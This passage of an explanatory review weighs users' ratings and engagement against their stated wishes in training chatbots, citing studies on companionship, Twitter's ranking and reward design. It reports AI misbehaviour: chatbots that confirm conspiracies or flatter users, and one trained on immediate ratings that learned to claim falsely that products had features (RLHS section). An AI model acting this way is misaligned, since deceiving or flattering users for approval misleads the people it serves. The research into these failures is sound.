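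People who spent more time with the chatbot, whichever version they had, ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. This held after adjusting for their loneliness, dependence and socialising at the start. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and someone having a bad month might both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier. At the same level of use, people with a voice version were slightly less lonely and dependent than people using text, so the amount of use alone does not explain the outcomes.

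*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people stop using AI, which avoids the problem that those who choose to use it heavily may already differ from others. The study paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The study detected no change in mood, general well-being or time spent working.

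These people were no worse off without ChatGPT on any of those measures, even though daily use would normally suggest that a product makes people's lives better. It may still have helped them get more done in the same hours of work. Most used it mainly for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about companionship. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may benefit most from it. Uneven dropout could also have distorted such a small effect, since 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

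### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Trials like these use conversations that researchers arranged. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

An AI model first discarded conversations with no bearing on this, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Anthropic, which ran the study with outside researchers, gives these rates for severe cases:

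| Risk | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide who is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The AI scripts a user's messages to a partner, and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. These rates count conversations that carried a risk, whether or not harm followed. Asking an AI what to say to an ex-partner may turn out fine, and a single conversation rarely reveals a person's values.

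Users asked the AI what to do or whether they were wrong and mostly accepted its answer, generally without being pushed.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true across topics, so the higher ratings aren't just because people rate personal chats more generously than failed attempts at coding.

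When there were signs that the user had acted on the conversation or adopted its conclusions, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average for distorted value judgements and actions but stayed above average for distorted beliefs.

The study compared different conversations and did not follow anyone from one rating to the next, so it doesn't show that people changed their minds once they saw the consequences. The low ratings also partly reflect the method. One of the main signs that someone had acted against their values was an expression of regret, such as saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me", and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result for beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to mark the AI down for confirming it. Waiting longer before asking for a rating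 therefore wouldn't necessarily help.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that scored highest on a reward model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This did not change the share of problematic answers much. A reward model can therefore avoid the bias in users' thumbs-up ratings, but this one did little to discourage the behaviour.

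### Evidence that companionship helps

Other research is more favourable to AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that they reduce loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, and less by being good at conversation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mostly about risks, accepts that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that feeling heard explained part of the relief. It adds that companions may be especially useful to people who struggle to take part in social life, for example because of a disability.

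The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the other person in that comparison was a stranger, and that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did. It also describes a study in which people who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but people who texted a randomly chosen human peer improved more. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

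These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' findings, because people can feel better after each conversation and still be no better off at the end of the month. The effects may also vary with age, attachment style and how someone uses the companion, as *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes. Kirk and colleagues studied the general public, and only 4% of their participants had been using AI for companionship daily, so their averages could miss both large benefits and serious harm among the people who rely on it most.

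Data on committed users are harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intense or personal use had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The links were weak. The researchers also measured current use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot as much as using it reduced their time with others. The 743 people who didn't answer the second survey may also have fared differently.

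Whether a chatbot's companionship helps someone probably depends on what it replaces. A housebound person who would otherwise watch television alone could gain a lot from an hour with a chatbot, while someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend could end up worse off. Both might give the chatbot five stars and use it again the next day.

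## Which signal should count when they disagree

Suppose a user writes in a chatbot's settings that it should criticise their drafts bluntly. Over the next month they give a thumbs-up to most of its praise and a thumbs-down to most of its criticism. The instruction and the ratings conflict, and collecting more of either won't show the developer which to follow.

Economists and philosophers argued about this kind of conflict long before chatbots. Some defer to what people choose, some to what people say on reflection, and others treat both as evidence of something else, such as the person's interests.

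### The case for choices

Economists have usually sided with choices. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) summarises the traditional reason, which is that behaviour has real consequences and self-reports usually don't. The bias that economists found in hypothetical answers about money supports this view. A chooser also knows things that a survey designer doesn't, such as how tired they are and whether they need the answer for an exam or a pub quiz.

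There is also a moral argument for relying on people's choices. The philosopher Thoma (2020) notes that economists who infer preferences from choices show humility about what is in other people's interests. Anyone who overrides a choice must claim to know better. The economist Woodford raises a similar worry about "nudges", which steer people without removing any options, because somebody still has to decide which way to steer and on what grounds. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel go further and define welfare in terms of choice, rather than treating choices only as evidence of how well someone's life is going.

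These arguments support ratings less than they seem to. A user who writes "be blunt" in the settings is also making a choice, and means it to govern later answers. Few people mean a thumbs-up on one answer as an order. A developer who sets the instruction aside because of the ratings is claiming to know what the user really wants, so the argument against paternalism applies here too.

Training a model on people's choices also differs from respecting each person's choice, because training can make almost every answer follow a mild majority preference. The case for relying on choices is strongest when someone decides deliberately, for themselves, between real alternatives. Cancelling a subscription fits that description much better than clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

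### The case for considered statements

People also have wishes about their own desires. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) builds an account of free will on this. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to determine what they do. Frankfurt calls a wish of that kind a second-order volition. A more everyday case, from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, is wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

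If an addict who wants to quit takes the drug, their choice shows only the desire they hoped to resist. A user who asks for blunt criticism may be in a milder version of the same position. They may know that they enjoy praise and have written the instruction so that this enjoyment wouldn't decide what they heard.

People can be sincere about what they say they want even when they usually act otherwise. Beshears and colleagues cite a US survey in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to quit. Those failed attempts are also behaviour, and they support what the smokers said.

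But Frankfurt was explaining what makes a will free, not which desires other people should satisfy. A wish about one's own desires can come from a parent, an employer or a fashionable book. Someone may want to be a person who thrives on harsh criticism but do worse with it. And stating a preference in a survey doesn't make it a second-order volition. PRISM's participants set their sliders before seeing any answers, so they had little opportunity to reflect.

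Informed-preference theories are meant to correct for hasty or ignorant wishes by counting what a person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. This works well for factual mistakes. If a rater picks a confident but wrong answer, we can show them the error and ask again.

Correcting preferences works less well for taste. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that someone has to apply a corrective filter to observed preferences, and that a fully informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this kind of correction treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If we ask people how warm a chatbot should be and correct their answers for mood, tiredness, loneliness and the wording of the question, there may be no preference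 left.

People can also give different answers when they reflect at different times. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with AI, so a developer can't just find their real preferences and satisfy them. In the four-week trial, the warm chatbots shaped people's interest in AI companionship in this way. A later answer isn't more correct than an earlier one unless the person has learned something relevant in between.

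### Treating both as evidence

Gabriel does not treat either signal as decisive. He compares six things that an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. He makes three objections to revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt their preferences to what they can get, so someone used to deprivation may ask for very little.

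The last objection also applies to stated preferences. A lonely person who no longer expects company may sincerely say that a chatbot is enough.

Interests aren't a sufficient guide either, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel therefore favours principles that let people direct an AI within limits, such as not harming others. Because people disagree about morality, he looks for a fair way to choose the principles, and he wants people to still endorse them after seeing how they work in practice. That last condition needs both signals, because people have to live under a rule and then say what they think of it.

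In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position by thinking about roles. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which are not the same as the user's preferences. It should not assume it knows what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It can put the person's values ahead of a passing request, and it should take other people's interests into account.

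When a developer asks which answer is more helpful, the rater applies a standard of helpfulness, much as a judge at a baking contest applies a standard for cakes. The rater can misapply that standard, and the answer they rate as more helpful may not be the one they would enjoy more. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might say they would personally enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted stories but still think the copyright holders should have a veto.

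Deciding who sets the standards is difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, but don't offer a final list. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found agreement on words such as "fairness" but much less on what they require. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes Gabriel's own definition of values as too vague to put into practice. Developers also can't work out how many compliments to allow from the ideal of a good assistant alone.

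Even so, this is the most defensible of the three positions, because defenders of the other two rely on it when they make exceptions. Those who favor choices rarely want to count a purchase made by mistake, and those who favor considered statements don't want to count a careless survey answer. To exclude these, they need a standard other than the signal itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances. If both signals are evidence, a developer needs to know when each is likely to mislead.

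### When choices are poor evidence of interests

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. They list five conditions under which the two are likely to differ. Their evidence comes mostly from pensions and other areas of personal finance, but all five conditions are common in chatbot use.

People often accept the defaults others set for them. At four companies where employees had to opt in to a retirement plan, 25 to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96% were in the plan. Most chatbot users likewise keep the default model and tone, so a developer who treats this as approval is mostly measuring the effect of its own choice of defaults.

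Hard problems lead people to put off choosing, avoid complicated options and make more random errors. One study of retirement plans found that participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional investment funds offered. A chatbot user comparing two long answers about tax law also faces a hard problem, and may choose the answer that looks simpler over one that includes necessary qualifications.

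People learn best from feedback on their own decisions. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone about a third less likely to pay it the next month. The quality of the feedback chatbot users get varies widely. Someone who runs faulty code can see within a minute that it doesn't work, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice to leave their partner may never find out whether it was good. A thumbs-up for working code therefore deserves more weight than one for relationship advice, even from a user who has asked for such advice a hundred times.

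**Marketing by others.** Some index funds charge about ten times as much as others for nearly the same investment, partly because of branding. A chatbot can market itself during a conversation, for instance by calling the user's question insightful. But a preference isn't always a mistake because persuasion helped create it. Beshears and colleagues suggest that it may be fine for people to buy Coke because they enjoy the brand, even if they prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting. Warmth may likewise be part of what people want from a conversation. It is more concerning when warmth leads them to think the answers are more accurate.

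**Choices over time.** Someone can prefer one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with an investment that costs 4 units and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, for a person who counts anything in the future at half its value. Suppose the investment is reading harsh comments on a draft. If the person decides a week ahead, both the cost and the benefit are in the future:

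−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

They ask for blunt criticism. When the comments arrive, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is in the future:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

A person might ask an AI for criticism, then give the response a thumbs-down because they would now rather have praise. They haven't lied or got any facts wrong, yet their instruction and their thumbs-down conflict. Their choices can't show which should count, because what they choose depends on when they are asked. Siding with the instruction requires a further judgement, for example that a benefit next week matters as much as one today.

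These conditions are reasons to look for other evidence, not proof that a choice was wrong. Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including what people choose when they have to make an active decision. When a company required new employees to say yes or no to the retirement plan, the enrolment rate was between the opt-in and automatic rates, slightly closer to the automatic one. This suggests that many who had failed to opt in were putting off the decision rather than deciding against saving.

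Other methods need more care with chatbots. Beshears and colleagues would give extra weight to the choices of experienced people, but long use of a chatbot may change what people want as well as teach them. They also note that averaging many people's choices removes random errors but not shared ones. If most raters mistake length for accuracy, adding more raters makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

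Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". They think governments may give advice when several measures of people's interests agree, as long as people can ignore it. When the measures conflict, they want the government to withdraw. A chatbot developer can't fully withdraw, because any chatbot it releases has some default tone.

### When engagement rises and welfare falls

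*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each social media user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the latest item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and the model counts only its welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy, so the platform's greed can't explain the result.

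The model carries over to a chatbot if each item is a reply. It needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of a reply while the user still has something to gain.
- W is what the user could get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each reply, that the user still has something to gain.
- p is the chance that a reply hooks the impulsive self, perhaps with a compliment or a teasing question at the end.

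A visit has two parts. In the useful part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, the user gains v − W from each reply. Then the user has what they came for, but may carry on out of impulse for another p/(1 − p) replies on average, losing W on each. So:

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8. The useful part then lasts 5 replies and is worth 5. The table shows what happens as the developer makes replies harder to resist but no more useful.

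| Chance that a reply hooks the user (p) | Replies per visit | User's welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Visits get longer while users get less out of them. Once p passes 5/6, a visit would do more harm than good on average, so the reflective self stays away. A developer who tracked only the length of visits would see steady improvement until visits suddenly stopped.

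Visits can also get longer because the developer has made the chatbot useful for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, the average visit lasts 8 replies and is worth 8. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.75, the average visit also lasts 8 replies but is worth only 2. A developer who looks only at average visit length can't tell these two chatbots apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement can rise while welfare falls even when users don't act on impulse, because a product can take longer to deliver less. Suppose each reply from a chatbot takes time that the user values at 1. One chatbot answers directly. Each reply is worth 3 and the user has a 0.5 chance of continuing after it, so the average visit lasts 2 replies and is worth 4 after subtracting the user's time. Another chatbot gives the same help in small pieces. Each reply is worth 1.5 and the chance of continuing is 0.8, so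 the average visit lasts 5 replies but is worth only 2.5.

The model suggests ways to tell good engagement from bad. A developer could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. It could insert a pause, since people who are still getting something useful will continue and people who were only hooked will tend to leave. It could also track the number of visitors along with the length of visits. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the product may be getting harder to resist and less worthwhile.

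The model's assumptions limit what it can show about chatbots. Chatbot users have to write the next message, which gives them more chances than an endless feed does to reflect and override the impulse to continue. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts that impulse, but previews of what comes next can trigger it again. A chatbot that ends each reply with a tempting offer may also trigger it.

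The other assumption is that the preferences people hold on reflection are the right ones. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this view without trying to prove it. But someone might plan to spend every evening on self-improvement, then have an hour of silly conversation with a chatbot and be better off for it.

### What people want for everyone and for themselves

Some conflicts don't come from impulse or error. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used six online surveys to ask Americans how a self-driving car should behave when it can save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

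Fewer people wanted to own a car programmed to minimise deaths. In another survey, participants imagined riding with someone such as a family member and rated out of 100 how likely they would be to buy different cars. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In a further survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car to buy themselves.

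Both answers are stated preferences, since nobody bought a car, so the difference between them isn't a gap between stated and revealed preferences. They differ because they answer different questions. People on foot are safer if other people's cars minimise deaths, but a buyer is safer inside a car that doesn't. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) also raises doubts about whether people who said they would use a self-sacrificing car would do so in a realistic setting.

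Someone going through a divorce may want their own chatbot to take their side and their partner's chatbot to be even-handed. If they support a rule that chatbots should be fair and then pay for a chatbot that isn't, the payment shows what suits them, but they may still have sincerely supported the rule.

When a feature affects only the user, such as a chatbot's sense of humour, the user's own choice should usually count. When it also harms other people, what people approve for everyone should count more, because a purchase reflects only the buyer's choice. Flattery can affect other people too. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people who got approval were less willing to apologise than people who got disapproval.

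However, people can approve of a rule without wanting it enforced. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did not want the government to require self-sacrificing cars. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevented if it discouraged people from buying self-driving cars that would prevent most accidents. An AI developer with strict rules could similarly lose users to a competitor with none. Choices therefore matter for predicting what people will do, even where they should count for little in deciding what the rule should be.

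### When statements are poor evidence

People may state a wish because it sounds good. Beshears and colleagues accept this, but argue that people also choose things to make an impression, and that a self-report usually reveals something about a person's goals. That is a fair defence of listening to statements, but it doesn't make numerical ratings reliable, because someone who wants to seem serious may rate accuracy at 95 when 70 would be closer to the truth.

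People's statements about what they want are also often vague. Two people who ask for an "honest" chatbot may disagree about whether it should volunteer that a poem is bad. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* suggests defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people which values guided choices they have made. Asking about specific choices makes a word like "honest" more concrete, but the answers depend on which choices people happen to remember.

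A more serious objection is that people don't know the trade-offs. In a survey, they can ask for an AI that is accurate, brief, warm and cautious without being told that more of one may mean less of another. *Preferences as fairness judgments* notes that ranking many options completely and consistently is an enormous burden for respondents.

The answer can also depend on how researchers ask. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes experiments by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Neither the choice nor the price is obviously the true preference. Developers can at least put the trade-off in the question, for example by asking whether someone would accept a colder tone for one fewer error in every twenty answers.

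It also matters who was asked. A constitution written by a thousand Americans may not suit users in Kenya. Choices have the same weakness, since people who never click thumbs up or down have no influence on a reward that developers build from those clicks. Counting everyone equally can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a majority verdict will let it through. They suggest that the people most directly affected could count for more when the question is what is harmful, though someone then has to decide who those people are.

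### Finding the cause of a gap

A developer can test these explanations on the user who asked for blunt criticism and then rewarded praise. If the user didn't mean the request, they would probably turn down a blunt mode that they had to keep for a month. If they mistook praise for an accurate assessment, as people in the flattery experiments seem to have done, their ratings should change once they see the faults that the praise ignored. If the thumbs-down was a momentary reaction to being criticized, they should rate the criticism higher a week later, after revising the draft.

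A user with poor self-insight, by contrast, would sincerely expect to prefer the blunt comments, but would still prefer the gentle ones a week later and with all the faults pointed out. In that case the ratings are the better guide to their taste, though not necessarily to what improves their writing.

A conflict may have several causes, and some conflicts will remain unresolved after every test. If one of these affects only the user, the written instruction should take priority, because the user can read and change it more easily than a preference that a developer has inferred from their clicks.

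| Cause of the gap | Signal it undermines | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Statements that cost nothing to make | The answer changes when it decides what the person gets or pays |
| Poor self-insight | People's accounts of what drives their choices | Their predictions fail when researchers vary one feature of an answer at a time |
| Mistaken belief | Ratings and choices that rest on the error | The choice changes once the person learns the relevant fact |
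| Impulse | Choices in the moment, time spent and return visits | The person chooses differently in advance, after a pause or when looking back |
| Effects on others | Private choices, as evidence about what the rule should be | The same person gives different answers for themselves and for everyone |
| Differences between groups | The comparison itself, though each signal may be right about those who gave it | The gap shrinks or disappears when both signals come from the same people |

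## Training and ranking systems that use both signals

Developers who know why two signals disagree still have to decide how to combine them. Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did, because people often click on posts they say they don't want to see. The most direct comparison of the two signals comes from Twitter.

### What Twitter's algorithm picked and what users wanted

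In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm favoured tweets that the person was likely to reply to, retweet or linger on, so its picks roughly represent revealed preferences. Participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

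In a 2023 preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues report that 62% of the political tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological set. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and made people feel worse about their political opponents. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the latest ones, but they wanted its political tweets less. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

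The algorithm's picks may reflect more than engagement, though. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, wrote about 8% of them but under 1% of the latest tweets. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting his posts, which he denied.

The researchers built a third list from the same 20 or so tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. In another version, they took half a point off any tweet that was hostile to the other political side. This penalty is too small to push a tweet the person wanted below one they were indifferent to, so it only affects the order of tweets with the same rating.

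| Average per tweet | Latest tweets | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference, with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wants more like it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Share hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

Ranking by stated preference made people happier and less angry than Twitter's algorithm did. The stated-preference score in the top row was bound to improve, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. Some of the rise in happiness may have a similar cause, since people reported in the same sitting how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it.

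The new list also had a drawback. It contained fewer tweets from people's political opponents, and it was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 33% of its political tweets, almost the same as the algorithm's 34%. The tie-break cut that share to 17%, and people wanted the resulting tweets just as much.

Nobody used these lists as a real feed, and the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in them. With thousands of tweets to choose from, a platform might find polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to see.

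Some kinds of behaviour also match what people say better than other kinds do. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to express values similar to their followers' own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own, and the mismatch was greater for Democrats than for Republicans.

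The posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies cause the gap, X could narrow it by giving them less weight, without surveying users. But replies were only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, or roughly 65 replies, so this explanation needs to be tested in an experiment.

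### Ratings after the outcome is known

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collecting ratings later would avoid this problem. In its main setting, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see what each of three products offers, but the shopper has to ask. The shopper then buys one or leaves.

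In ordinary preference training, the shopper rates the chatbot at this point, but in the hindsight version the shopper first finds out whether the product has the feature. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and acting on bad advice could harm people, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcome. The simulation uses the product's real features rather than the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

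A language model also played the shoppers and gave the ratings. When it rated immediately, training made the ratings go up while the purchases got worse, because the chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try a chatbot trained in one of the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
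| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A purchase without the required feature has a value of −1, and buying nothing has a value of 0. For a purchase with the feature, the value is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gives a value of 0.8.

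People rated the two chatbots almost identically before they knew the outcome, so a developer who relied on those ratings could not have told which one was misleading its users.

The result is weaker than the sample of 200 participants implies, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance for just ten shopping scenarios, and one unusual scenario could have had a large influence. Shopping for a listed feature is also one of the easiest cases to judge in hindsight, since a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to confront their sister may never learn what would have happened otherwise. And if a chatbot confirms a false belief, the user may keep rating it highly, as Sharma and colleagues found in real conversations with Claude.

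Developers can also learn from how users reply to a model's answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets something else, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The model then re-evaluates its answer with the complaint as added context. If a word now seems less likely to belong in a good answer, training makes the model less likely to use it in similar situations.

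Training on users' follow-up messages needs no rating form, and a complaint explains what went wrong, which a thumbs-down does not. But users usually send these messages before they have acted on the advice. They also complain about correct answers, so a model that treated every objection as a correction would learn to give in even when it was right.

### Combining ratings with written principles

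A developer can also have an AI grade each answer against a written principle, as in constitutional AI, and combine that grade with users' ratings. Flattery should affect the AI's grade less than users' ratings, because the grade doesn't depend on enjoying the conversation. But false claims can still mislead the grader. In Liang and colleagues' training, an AI rater rewarded false claims about products until it was given the outcome. A principle such as "be honest" therefore works only if the grader can check the facts.

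Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions shows why a developer might want a second signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the model that predicted these reactions gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely respond to a refusal with "Love". It also did poorly at telling factual answers from false ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward, learned from trained annotators, to counteract it.

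To stop the chatbot from saying goodbye too often, the paper suggests that developers could, in future work, aim for Love reactions only among answers that already score well for helpfulness, instead of giving each reward a weight.

### A weighted sum and a hard minimum

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Someone asks a chatbot whether their business plan, which leaves out rent, is ready to send to a bank. Answer A calls the plan impressive and suggests a better title. Answer B says the idea is good but the bank will notice the missing rent. The developer's principle is to point out any mistake that could affect the user's decision.

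All the scores below are illustrative. Later approval is what the user thinks of the answer a month afterwards.

| Score out of 10 | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 9 | 6 |
| Compliance with the principle | 3 | 9 |
| Later approval | 5 | 7 |

Suppose the developer uses a weighted sum, with 60% on the immediate rating and 20% on each of the other two:

Answer A: 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.0

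Answer B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.8

Answer A wins, although it breaks the principle and the user later thinks less of it. If the developer keeps the same weights but adds a hard minimum that rejects any answer scoring below 6 on the principle, A is rejected and B wins.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 7.0 | 6.8 | A |
| Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
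| Weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, with a minimum of 6 on the principle | Rejected | 6.8 | B |

A small change in the weights also changes the winner. If the other two scores share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the immediate rating gets more than about 57% of the total. The developer sets the weights and the minimum, usually without giving users or the people who helped write the principles a say. Meta's researchers tried several weights on Love and judged a moderate one to be a good balance. This was sensible engineering, but they were also deciding how much helpfulness to give up for warmth.

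A hard minimum can reject good answers. If the grader wrongly gives B a 5, the developer has no acceptable answer left and needs a fallback, which might be a needless refusal. Such mistakes would be common with ten minimums instead of one. A minimum seems best for the few faults that charm should never excuse, such as inventing a fact, while a weighted sum suits matters of degree like length and tone.

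A principle has even less influence in the Twitter study's tie-break than in a weighted sum. If this developer ranked by immediate rating and used the principle only to break ties, A would easily rank first.

### Asking about specific features

A developer can't tell from a score of 2 out of 5 what to change. A simple remedy is to ask for a reason with each rating. PRISM's participants revealed more about how long they wanted answers to be when they commented on particular answers than when they used sliders about values.

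*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a system that uses both signals for the AI summaries shown above search results. People rate a summary from 1 to 5, then tick reasons such as "Too Verbose" or "Not What I Wanted". In one case, someone looking for a conference poster layout viewed the summary for 42.6 seconds, then searched for a two-column poster, the layout the summary had recommended. They ticked "Too Verbose" but left "Not What I Wanted" blank. Given the search and the feedback, the developer should shorten the summary and keep the advice. Viewing time alone might have suggested interest without showing that the summary was too long.

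The form shows people who give a 4 or 5 only reasons for being satisfied, so someone who found a summary useful but too long can't say so without lowering their rating. If most people are satisfied, the developer could miss a very common complaint.

### Helping people work out what they want

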